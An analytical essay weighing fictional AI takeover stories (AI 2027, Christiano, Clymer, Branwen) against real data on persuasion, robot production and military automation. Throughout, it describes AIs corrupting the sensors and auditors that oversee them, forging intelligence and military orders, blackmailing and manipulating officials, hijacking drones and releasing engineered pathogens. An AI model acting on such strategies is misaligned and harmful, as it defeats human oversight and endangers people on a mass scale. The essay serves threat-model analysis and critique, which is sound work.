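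One of Christiano's examples is policing. A police force wants to prevent crime, but it can measure complaints and people's sense of security. It can improve both by catching criminals, or by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expects a powerful enough optimiser to end up doing the latter. In his example from law, legislators want to solve their constituents' problems, and they use AI to write laws that seem to do so. Eventually the easiest way to make a law look successful is to make the problem harder to see.

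The problem persists even when people correct the proxies, because they eventually leave that work to AI, which they must also judge by some measure.

Systems that want influence for its own sake give sensible policy advice so that people will consult them more often. Screening for these systems is difficult because if people give more authority to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain authority. Christiano argues that any such defence works only while the defenders understand more than the systems they are checking.

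*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes the repairs in much more detail. In one war game, an army's drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications from it, so that everything looks fine from headquarters. The army responds by checking with satellites as well. This repair and the others in the story are good ones.

| Repair | Why it works at first | Why it stops working |
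|---|---|---|
| Penalise any fraud that comes to light later | Systems must produce results that will still look honest next year | A fraud that never comes to light brings no penalty |
| Add cameras, satellites and records of auditors' emails | Whoever corrupts one camera still has a hundred others to deal with | Machines build, install and maintain the cameras |
| Train AI watchdogs to explain dangers | People understand the warnings and act on them | People can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones, and grow numb |
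| Make someone liable for any harm a drone does | Drone crime falls | Only AI systems understand the rules and the surveillance behind them |

The first two repairs, heavier penalties and more cameras, both help as long as people control the chance that fraud is discovered. Suppose a fraud gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *F* if somebody does, and the chance of discovery is *p*. Fraud is then profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pF*, or when *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *F*). If the penalty is 99 times the gain, fraud is profitable only when the chance of discovery is below 1 per cent. Once AI systems run the cameras, they can push *p* towards zero, and at zero no penalty deters fraud, however large it is.

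By the end of the story, nobody can tell without asking another AI whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. Ordinary AI auditors always report that there is no problem, and those trained to be sceptical always report one that they cannot demonstrate in terms people would understand, so investigators learn nothing from either. Experts are not very surprised when the machines finally seize the sensors. To build better sensors, the experts would have had to think of new things to measure, and people do that far too slowly to keep up.

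The mechanism is convincing, but it depends on society rejecting every fix that would slow the economy to a speed people can follow. Christiano's explanation is that governments can tell which safety proposals would make them less competitive, and they strongly prefer the ones that would not. A society that accepted being somewhat less competitive could keep a few important checks under human control, although no country in the story risks doing so alone.

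### Getting by without trust

The forged intelligence in Clymer's story works without any leader having to trust an AI, but it requires that spies and analysts work mainly with digital material and that no well-placed human source contradicts the forgery in time. The lie has to last only until a faked military order starts the war. In 2028, Agent-5 tells American commanders a similar story about terrifying new Chinese weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. But the American commanders know that their information comes from an AI, and they have learned to believe it.

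In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy hardly tries to win trust. One copy can write a reply every second, so it can keep 3,600 people busy if each gets an answer about once an hour, and a million copies could occupy 3.6 billion. Clippy gets the security researchers studying it fired by posting hateful messages in their style. It gives other people personalised ideologies, or blackmails them with material from their own phones. It trains imitations of presidents and other important targets, then tests messages on the imitations until it finds one that will extract a password or cause panic.

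Branwen describes Clippy's hold over people as relatively weak, but Clippy needs only a few days of confusion. Its plan does depend on colleagues knowing one another largely through their online accounts, and on people not being suspicious of strangers on video calls. Some of the plan would fail if employers spoke to staff in person before firing them, or if governments confirmed alarming messages face to face, though those governments would react more slowly to real emergencies.

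### What persuasion experiments have found

By 2026 AI was better than skilled humans at changing strangers' minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, who rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. AI moved them 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

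The AI won largely by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely detect falsehoods, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied.

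The last result is the most worrying for a story about advisers, because it suggests that a client without other sources may not notice false information. But the participants were members of the public, not officials with staff and files. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later.

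People who are persuaded of a view may not act on it. In the same project, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers did, out of a possible £1. But an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), measured opinions as well as behaviour such as giving away a bonus or switching to another charity. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, it found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. An official convinced by Agent-5's argument might therefore still not sign the order.

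*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence against hidden influence being effective. The researchers built a chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical referendum. Among people whose chatbots had stayed neutral, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

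The hidden campaign mostly failed because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw a mention. Even so, the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. These results make any takeover that depends on an AI secretly steering the general public through everyday chats much less plausible.

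These results count less against Agent-5, because officials ask it for hours a day about the policies it wants to influence, which is more like the open conversation than the hidden campaign. One result does suggest that more hours don't simply mean more influence. Velez and colleagues found that people whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, yet their views moved no further. But the mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, and an adviser's briefing would be much longer.

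There is also little evidence so far that Clippy's tailor-made ideologies would work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that personalising the arguments added less than half a percentage point to their persuasive effect, while instructing a model to pack in facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The models had only a person's opinion, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party, whereas Clippy has every word that its most important targets ever put online. Nobody has tested persuasion with that much private material, and blackmail works differently from persuasion.

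### Whether officials would follow the advice

Some people in power already consult AI. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used chatbots for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Bloomberg that he used at least ten custom agents for work such as research and preparing for meetings, though his company sells such tools. All three could still do their jobs if they lost access, whereas *AI 2027* describes officials who would feel as if they had lost their laptop and their best friend.

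*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises a long line of research in which people often reject an algorithm's advice, even when they know that it is more accurate and that ignoring it will cost them money. Experts tend to do this more than others, which should slow Agent-5 down among generals and senior civil servants. But in some experiments from the same literature, people preferred identical advice when it came from an algorithm.

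*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why sensible people might override a good algorithm. In the model, others judge a worker's ability partly by whether the worker follows or overrides the algorithm. Less able workers would do better to follow it, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. A minister who always agreed with the chatbot would face the same problem, since voters might question whether the minister was needed. In *AI 2027*, reputation instead encourages officials to accept Agent-5's help, because those who refuse it look backward and lose to those who accept it. This requires Agent-5's advice to win visible contests, and there is very little time for that before the end of December.

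Future officers may be less stubborn than this research suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each participant had to identify a military target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The study found some evidence that cadets were better at judging when to rely on AI than similar members of the public. But cadets are not serving commanders, and the task was hypothetical. Knowing when to rely on AI also protects people mainly from an adviser whose mistakes they can see. Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else on almost every subject, so a careful officer who tracked its record would learn to follow it.

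## Workers, factories and robots

An AI in a data centre can design machines and give orders, but people or other machines have to do the physical work. In *AI 2027* and in Clymer's story, the AI directs human workers until it has enough robots. In Christiano's 2021 story, people automate the factories long before anything goes badly wrong. Branwen's Clippy obtains new hardware and then nanomachines, and the story never mentions who builds either.

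### The special economic zones

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, America and China both open special economic zones in 2028 to speed up their military build-up. AI plans production in the zones, and the governments waive red tape. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there to work for very high salaries and a share in the companies. Agent-5 directs every detail of construction through their smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, because its designs are generations ahead of anything the builders know.

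Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this economy would double in about a year if it had to make everything itself. Trade with the ordinary economy shortens the doubling time, especially at first, when the zones can buy plenty of existing equipment and take it apart. Later the zones need more than people can supply. By late 2029 people have only a few niche trades left with the robots, such as finding old machines and selling them for scrap.

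People grant Agent-5 all of this access, and some early investors become trillionaires as a result. Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed because, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually gain by starting on space a few years later. If the factories took ten years instead of two, Agent-5 could go on advising politicians in the meantime. So a reader who doubts that the robots could be built this quickly has reason to doubt the 2030 date of the attack, but much less reason to doubt that people lose control at the end of 2027.

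### Converting factories and copying them

The robot economy grows in two ways. It first takes over existing factories, and then its factories build more factories.

Kokotajlo and colleagues model the takeover of existing plants on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks. In their scenario, a million superintelligences organise the conversion, and it happens about five times faster. They call this estimate a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain.

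American aircraft production illustrates the guess. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase in four years. At five times the speed, the same increase would take just under ten months. If the world were installing 750,000 industrial robots a year at the start of 2028, roughly where current growth leads, a sixteenfold increase at that speed would bring the rate to 12 million a year, or a million a month, before the end of the year. The scenario's figure is therefore consistent with its assumption.

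It is harder to say whether the assumption is right. Wartime production suffered from shortages and confusion that better planning could have avoided. But better planning does little to shorten the time concrete takes to set or ships take to cross an ocean. Wartime engineers also mostly built kinds of aircraft they already understood, while Agent-5's factories would be making robots that nobody had made before.

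The scenario's main evidence on factories that build factories is Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. Nobody has weighed the plant, so Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. They expect the true figure to be lower because a skyscraper needs stronger supports. At 590,000 tons, the plant would make its own weight in cars in about five months.

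This is clever, but it leaves out the suppliers. The Shanghai plant uses steel, aluminium, electronics and other inputs that others make. An economy that reproduces itself also has to reproduce the steelworks, mines, chip factories and power stations. It must also wait for each new factory to open. In 2019, Tesla took about a year to go from breaking ground in Shanghai to delivering its first cars.

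A simple calculation shows how much these two omissions matter. Suppose that everything the factories make goes into new factories, and that each makes *a* times its own weight in a year. If new factories opened immediately, their number would double every (ln 2)/*a* years. If each takes a year to build, the growth rate *g* is lower and satisfies *g* = *a*·e^(−*g*), because the factories that open this year were made from last year's smaller output. The Shanghai plant alone has an *a* of about 2.5. If, for illustration, its suppliers' factories weigh four times as much as the plant, including them lowers *a* to 0.5.

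| What has to be copied | Doubling time if new factories open at once | Doubling time if each takes a year to build |
|---|---|---|
| The car plant alone | 3 months | 9 months |
| The plant and suppliers four times as heavy | 17 months | 24 months |

A doubling time of one year is defensible because it falls in the middle of this range. Two years would be just as defensible. Either is extraordinarily fast for an economy, since the human economy doubles about every 20 years and China's has sometimes doubled in less than ten.

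Binder (2026), who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, also arrives at about a year in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses standard data on American industry to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could double its output. His estimate is useful because it does not depend on the weight of a skyscraper, but it assumes full automation. If robots did only 90 per cent of the work, the economy would still need people for the other 10 per cent, and it could not double the number of workers every year.

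### Forethought's three stages

*The industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the longest version of this argument and divides the growth into three stages. At first AI directs human workers, as Agent-5 does through the workers' glasses, and this alone might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automatic factories using present-day physical technology copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines made possible by nanotechnology might copy themselves within days or weeks.

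The first stage matters most for a takeover because it needs no robots, so an AI with good enough instructions and willing workers could begin at once. The tenfold figure depends on how much better a worker becomes with a perfect adviser, and part of the argument compares average workers with the best ones. A reader, David Manheim, objected that Hadshar and Davidson relied too heavily on a normal distribution of worker quality. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, as he thinks more realistic, the gain from bringing everyone up to their level would be much larger. That holds only if the best workers are better because of what they know. A novice told through an earpiece exactly where to weld will still weld poorly for some time.

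The nanotechnology estimate rests partly on how fast living things reproduce. Another reader questioned why biology should set a limit, since nobody treats a cheetah's speed as the limit for a machine. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly point out that plants and insects often double within weeks, and imagine an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Their story uses a less extreme assumption, speeding up economic growth roughly 32 times (about one and a half orders of magnitude), so that 20 years of growth takes about seven and a half months.

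These estimates have much in common. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought report on the same subject, so that agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Materials, building time and permits

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses both the case for doubling every week and the natural resources that would limit it. In the early years, the robots would need little material. Twelve million robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh 840,000 tons, little more than half the weight of the cars the Shanghai plant makes every year. Steel would not run short for a long time, though special materials such as the magnets in electric motors might. The factories, power lines and solar panels would need far more material than the robots themselves.

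Kokotajlo and colleagues do not expect the robot economy to run out of minerals. They argue that it would use human mines at first, and that by the time it outgrew them, the AIs would have found new deposits, invented better ways to process ore and sent robots to mine the seabed. This argument is stronger on whether the minerals exist than on how soon they could be mined. A new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Agent-5 could shorten the exploration and permitting that take up much of that time, but it would still have to dig the mine and build the road to it, and it would have about a year before its own growth made the mine too small.

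Sceptics often combine such delays into a single argument, which Scott Alexander describes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Shortages of computing power slow down AI research, while building times and regulations slow down automation. In this argument, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the result to get a little better again, so the whole process takes decades. *AI 2027* responds to the first delay by arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, so AI can become superintelligent before the factories change at all. The factories still have to be built after that, and the scenario relies on a superintelligence to build them quickly.

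In the zones, the government waives its own regulations, which it has a strong reason to do if it fears losing a war. This part of the story does not require a superintelligence. But some countries can waive regulations more easily than others, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage here. They also consider a country that develops advanced AI later than its rivals but builds factories faster.

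### The number of robots in mid-2030

*AI 2027* gives enough figures to estimate how many robots exist when the AI attacks. At the end of 2028, the zones are making robots at a rate of 12 million a year, and the attack comes 18 months later. If output doubles every *T* years, the zones build 12 million × (*T*/ln 2) × (2^(1.5/*T*) − 1) robots in those 18 months.

| Doubling time | Robots built in 18 months | Yearly output at the end | People for each new robot |
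|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 million | 34 million | 250 |
| 7.6 months | 46 million | 62 million | 175 |
| 6 months | 61 million | 96 million | 130 |
| 3 months | 273 million | 768 million | 29 |

The second row uses the growth rate derived from the scenario's increase of one and a half orders of magnitude. The robots built during 2028 would add only a few million to each total.

The world has about 8 billion people, so robots are a small minority in every row. A robot that works 160 hours a week works as many hours as four people with ordinary jobs, so 32 million robots might replace about 130 million workers, and 273 million might replace just over a billion. To build 8 billion robots by mid-2030, the zones would have to double their output every 46 days from the start of 2029.

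The totals are too small to fit the scenario's description of early 2030, when the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean and is about to cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Thirty-two million robots would not need that much space, and they could not build on that scale in 18 months unless each was vastly more productive than any present-day machine. The scenario predicts that doubling times will keep shrinking as designs improve, but the description makes sense only if they shrink a great deal within about a year. It is easier to believe that in mid-2030 there would be tens of millions of robots and most of the planet would still look much as it does now.

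### How far the real robots have to go

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024, and the number in operation reached a record 5 million. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, mostly machines that do a particular job outside manufacturing. Nearly half of those move goods.

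A million robots a month is 20 times the 2025 rate of industrial installations. If installations grew by 11 per cent a year, they would reach that rate in about 29 years. Growth has been slower over the longer term. The 542,076 robots installed in 2024 were a little more than double the number installed ten years earlier, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025).

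People also still do most factory work. The world average is 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Even South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has 1,066, or more than nine employees for each robot. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a few movements at a fixed station. They can weld car bodies very well, but they could not build another factory.

Humanoid robots are closer to the robots in the stories, because they can in principle use tools and buildings made for people. Makers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought the year's total to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

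Humanoid shipments averaged about 5,300 a month in the third quarter. A million a month is almost 190 times as many, or between seven and eight doublings. Growth from the first half of the year to the third quarter was fast enough to double shipments about every eight months. If that pace continued, they would reach a million a month in late 2031, three years after the scenario's zones reach that rate. To get there by the end of 2028, shipments would have to double a little faster than every four months. Two figures from one year are weak evidence for a trend, but they show that the scenario requires shipments to double about twice as often as they do in the current boom.

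Eastmoney reports that most of the recent growth came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, so shipments are a poor measure of how many humanoids can do a factory worker's job. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September. It told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing a robot fit for mass production and setting up a supply chain are entirely separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). A superintelligence could help most with the prototype and the design, because the supply chain requires machines and parts that other factories have to make first.

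The robots are also mostly in China. Chinese manufacturers accounted for more than 97 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). China also has about 2 million industrial robots and accounts for 54 per cent of new installations, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In *AI 2027* the stronger AI is American, and both countries fill with new factories at about the same speed. In practice, an American Agent-5 would start with a much smaller robot industry than its Chinese counterpart, which would make the secret bargain between the two AIs more valuable to Agent-5.

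### Factories that people no longer understand

Of all the stories, Christiano's from 2021 requires the most factories before people lose control, but it gives no dates or production targets. Ordinary investment pays for the factories. Investors see huge solar farms going up and can't tell whether it is a bubble, but they invest for fear of missing out. Automated systems finance new computing clusters, robots build them, and new chip factories go up at unprecedented speed.

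In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, industrial centres spread into parts of the world where few people used to live, and most of their output goes into new construction several steps removed from anything a person would use. Academics stop contributing to engineering and instead study the machines that AI has designed, much as biologists study organisms. Chief executives still decide what to delegate, and AI assistants explain the business to them.

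The zones in *AI 2027* also put most of their output into building more factories, as any economy must in order to double every year. This makes Christiano's picture of incomprehensible industry more plausible. Customers notice when a factory makes bad shoes, but if it makes parts for machines that make parts for other factories, its customers are machines too, and people can judge the result only by figures that other machines report.

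Christiano gives the building work years and does not need a superintelligence to manage it. His three-year version would still need very fast growth. An automated sector that began as 1 per cent of the economy and doubled every year would reach only about 8 per cent of the economy's original size in three years, which hardly fits a world that people feel they can no longer stop. If the work takes ten or 30 years, which he also considers possible, his story requires much less of the robots than *AI 2027* does.

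### Front companies and hidden bases

In Clymer's story, U3 cannot wait for zones or investors, so it begins with the front companies it uses for biological research. These companies have several laboratories in poorly regulated countries, with equipment that mixes and measures thousands of tiny samples in parallel. The staff wear headsets that film everything they see, and the workers in Moscow, who are in their twenties, get their instructions in Russian through earbuds. They believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. One morning they find a dead ferret covered in yellow fuzz and conclude that something has gone horribly wrong.

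Nobody finds the earbuds odd, because OpenEye has recently released Nova and many companies now use AI to manage people this way. U3 doesn't need robots for this, but it does need taking orders from an AI to be normal. Economic integration helps U3 avoid suspicion even though nobody has put it in charge of the laboratories.

The speed is the weak point, because the laboratories are supposed to meet biosafety level 4, the highest standard, used for the most dangerous germs. Only about 50 such laboratories exist worldwide, and a new one normally takes years to build and approve. U3 might ignore the standard and accept some workers' deaths, but an outbreak near one of its laboratories could reveal the plan before it was ready.

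U3 also builds bases on every major continent. They hold batteries, AI chips, excavators, concrete mixers, manufacturing machines and a lot of military equipment, under large canopies that make them harder to see from space. U3 finds criminal gangs and cult leaders it can manipulate, and vaccinates them in advance or mails them protective suits. When the pandemic comes, it invites them to the bases, where they set up production lines for simple things such as radios, cameras and vaccines. U3 monitors everyone with cameras and microphones, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by the next morning.

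A company can buy excavators without attracting attention, but buying them for sites around the world, along with AI chips and weapons, would be much harder to hide from suppliers, neighbours and tax offices. The canopies don't hide the sites well either. After the attack, government analysts search satellite images for suspicious camps that appeared in the previous months, and they find enough to bomb. U3 survives because many of the sites are decoys. It has to keep the bases secret only until the pandemic, and the story would be more believable with a few bases than with dozens.

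The people in the bases make up for an almost complete lack of robots. In Clymer's story, people outnumber robots a million to one in August 2026, which would mean about 8,000 robots worldwide. Manufacturers shipped more than four times that many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so on this one point the real world is ahead of the story.

U3's robots outnumber its human labourers by 2031. This takes far fewer robots than it would in *AI 2027*, because only about 240 million people, 3 per cent of humanity, are still alive in January 2027, and only some of them work for U3. But U3 has also destroyed most of its suppliers, so it has to rebuild from salvage and whatever its bases contain, whereas the early robot economy in *AI 2027* grows quickly partly because it can buy from the human economy. Whether U3 could rebuild this way is part of the question of how machines keep running without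 willing people.

### Nanomachines without a builder

Clippy has even less industry behind it. In the second week of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, it moves to more secure hardware "while manufacturing hardware tailored to its own needs". Branwen doesn't name a factory. Once engineers have finished designing a chip, an advanced factory usually takes around three months to turn a silicon wafer into finished chips. In the story, the world is also in a sudden recession at the time, and much of the internet is switched off.

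Nanomachines soon follow and turn people into "gray goo". Branwen rejects the oldest version of this idea, a single virus-sized machine that can take any molecule apart, as impossible under thermodynamics and chemistry. Clippy instead has an ecosystem of different machines that devour, copy themselves and coordinate without central control. Each runs a neural network with about 10,000 parameters. The design is loosely inspired by xenobots, small living robots that researchers have made from frog cells.

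The best-known expert criticism concerns machines that build things atom by atom, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that there would not be room for them, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them where they were wanted.

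Drexler replied that his machines did not need such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things. The physicist Richard Jones raised another difficulty in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At that scale, heat constantly shakes everything and surfaces stick together, so small copies of ordinary gears and arms would work badly, whereas living cells are soft and make use of the shaking.

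Branwen's design avoids much of this criticism because it is closer to biology than to tiny gears. The size of its neural network is not absurd either, since 10,000 parameters at eight bits each would fit into about 40,000 letters of DNA, somewhat more than the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. But calculating with the parameters is harder than storing them, and nobody has made a cell that runs such a network while it hunts people. Like living cells, these machines would also need energy and raw materials, and they would have to get past immune systems that have had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to infection.

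Someone would still have to make the first tiny factory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which Branwen's page links to, suggests a way. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins without knowing who they are working for. The proteins assemble into the first factory, which builds the rest. This would give Clippy a builder at almost no cost, in a role similar to that of U3's workers with their earbuds. But the design would have to work on nearly the first attempt, with hardly any experiments. U3 runs thousands of tests in parallel, and waiting for experiments is still its biggest delay.

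Hadshar and Davidson place nanotechnology at the end of their industrial explosion, after years of work by people under AI direction and by robot factories. Clippy reaches nanotechnology within a month of its escape, while its enemies are shutting down the networks around it.

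## Weapons and armed forces

An AI that controls data centres, advisers and factories can still lose them to an army, whose soldiers can cut a power line or bomb a building whatever the AI has told their president. In most of the takeover stories, the AI therefore gains command of an armed force. People give it weapons, it hijacks or tricks existing forces, or it makes its own.

| AI | How it gets force | What people must already have automated or connected |
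|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 | Commanders hand it weapons during an arms race | Weapons design and production, then the decision to fire |
| The automated armies in Christiano's stories | Governments build them up over years | Nearly the whole chain of command, including any unit that could put down a mutiny |
| Clippy | It hijacks drones | Drones that take instructions over the internet |
| U3, to start a war | It forges evidence and an order | Intelligence and orders that travel over networks |
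| U3, afterwards | It makes pathogens, then missiles, drones and armed robots | Laboratories whose staff take instructions from an AI |
| Consensus-1 | It makes pathogens and drones | Nothing beyond the industry it already runs |

### Weapons that people hand over

In August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the President asks whether it is safe to put AI into military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are thoroughly tested and fully obedient. His officials worry more about China. They fear that a country six months behind in AI could be left blind and defenceless against hacking, and they ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would escape and ally itself with a foreign power, and the officials agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.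 The government that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe is thus somewhat prepared for an AI that escapes, but not for one that everyone wants to give more authority.

Agent-5 is promoted in 2028. It tells American commanders about Chinese threats, including hypersonic missiles and a nuclear first strike planned with AI's help, and promises that weapons able to resist them will be ready within a few months. The commanders then let machines attack without a person approving each attack. By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and long-range missiles that are harder to shoot down.

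Even without Agent-5's lies, armed forces would have a reason to want speed, because a drone swarm that has to wait for a person to approve every shot will usually lose to one that doesn't. Two honest governments could reach the same point without a misaligned AI, only more slowly. The timing is harder to believe, because armed forces in peacetime often take ten years or more to bring a major weapon into service. Ukraine and Russia have adopted new drones within months, but they were at war. The commanders in the story are at peace, and much of their alarm comes from Agent-5.

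In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, two misaligned AIs each control a great power's army by 2029, and neither wants to fight the other. They can disarm without trusting each other by designing a new AI together, which gradually replaces each country's old one. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight 30 per cent of its own machines as well as all of the other side's. Once the replacement is complete, one AI controls the armed forces of both powers, and people can no longer turn to one army for protection against the other.

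In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, armies become automated without any single decision to hand them over. When military leaders give an order and nothing happens, they may panic and respond forcefully, but their response has to pass through the same automated system and can fail in the same way, without the AI firing a weapon.

This route requires more military automation than any other. If a general ignores an order today, the government sends someone to arrest the general. Christiano's leaders are helpless only if machines would also have to make the arrest, so a country that kept even a few capable units under human command would have some way to respond. But in his 2021 story, military pressure stops governments from scrapping automated factories, and the same pressure would discourage them from keeping soldiers who are slower than drones.

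### Hijacked drones and a forged order

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, bomb threats, a manifesto and environmental lawsuits accompany Clippy's drone attack on the national laboratory. The laboratory's own safety equipment does much of the damage, because a fire and a power failure set off explosive fuses designed to cut the machine's power and data connections within milliseconds.

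Clippy therefore needs only a small attack, which makes the episode more believable. But a consumer drone flies for about half an hour, so Clippy could use only those that someone had left charged and ready near the laboratory. Branwen includes military drones among those Clippy takes over, but armed forces generally control theirs over encrypted links, not through a consumer cloud service.

The same kind of hijacking would be more dangerous in a world with more robots. RAND, the American research organisation, has warned policymakers that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI. A separate RAND exercise used a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. This danger mostly lies in the future, because there are still only tens of thousands of humanoid robots. But it grows as industry buys more robots, even if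 armies never give weapons to an AI.

Branwen also hints at nuclear weapons without explaining how Clippy would use them. The story lists things that people are not supposed to do, such as leaving arsenals open to cyberattack, setting bomb passwords to eight zeros and launching bombers because of a bear. The bear refers to a real incident, although no bombers were launched. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence that turned out to be a bear. The wrong alarm went off at another base, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Such accidents are evidence that false information can mislead the people who handle nuclear weapons, but not that an outsider could launch the weapons directly. The story does end with a missile launch, but it is aimed at the stars and happens after humanity has already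 lost.

In Clymer's story, U3 starts its war by deceiving people. In July 2026, an officer on an American warship near Taiwan gets a call in the voice of a commander. The caller says that Chinese boats are on their way to Taiwan and orders him to strike a Chinese base before it strikes him. He checks the authentication codes, which match, and approves the strike. The President is also surprised, but he is unwilling to tell voters the strike was a mistake, and he persuades Congress to authorise force. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their conventional long-range missiles.

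This plan requires networks but very little automation, because a human officer decides to fire. A rule that keeps humans in the loop would therefore not have prevented it. U3 needs current codes, access to military communications and an officer who attacks a nuclear power without first calling back on another line. It also needs a president who won't admit the mistake in the first few hours. U3 has prepared for that with weeks of forged intelligence, so both governments already expect a war. U3 hopes for a full nuclear war, but officials find the circumstances suspicious and hold back.

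In Clymer's story, the United States has also given AI military work. OpenEye's defence arm works with about thirty small teams across government agencies and contractors on projects such as tennis-ball-sized satellites and directed-energy weapons. An agreement between the United States and China restricts the most powerful AI but exempts military use. U3 uses none of these weapons in its attack.

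### The same pathogens with and without an industrial empire

*AI 2027* and Clymer's story both end with an AI using engineered pathogens to kill most of humanity. By then, Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* runs most of the world's industry and commands its armies, while U3 in Clymer's story runs a few laboratories through front companies. If both AIs can kill most of humanity this way, the killing itself requires very little industrial or military integration.

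The two AIs differ much more in how they deal with the survivors. U3 thinks a pandemic would not be enough for victory, because it would not reach nuclear submarine crews or fighter pilots rushed into shelters. The surviving forces could then destroy U3's new bases, so U3 first tricks the United States and China into using up their missiles on each other.

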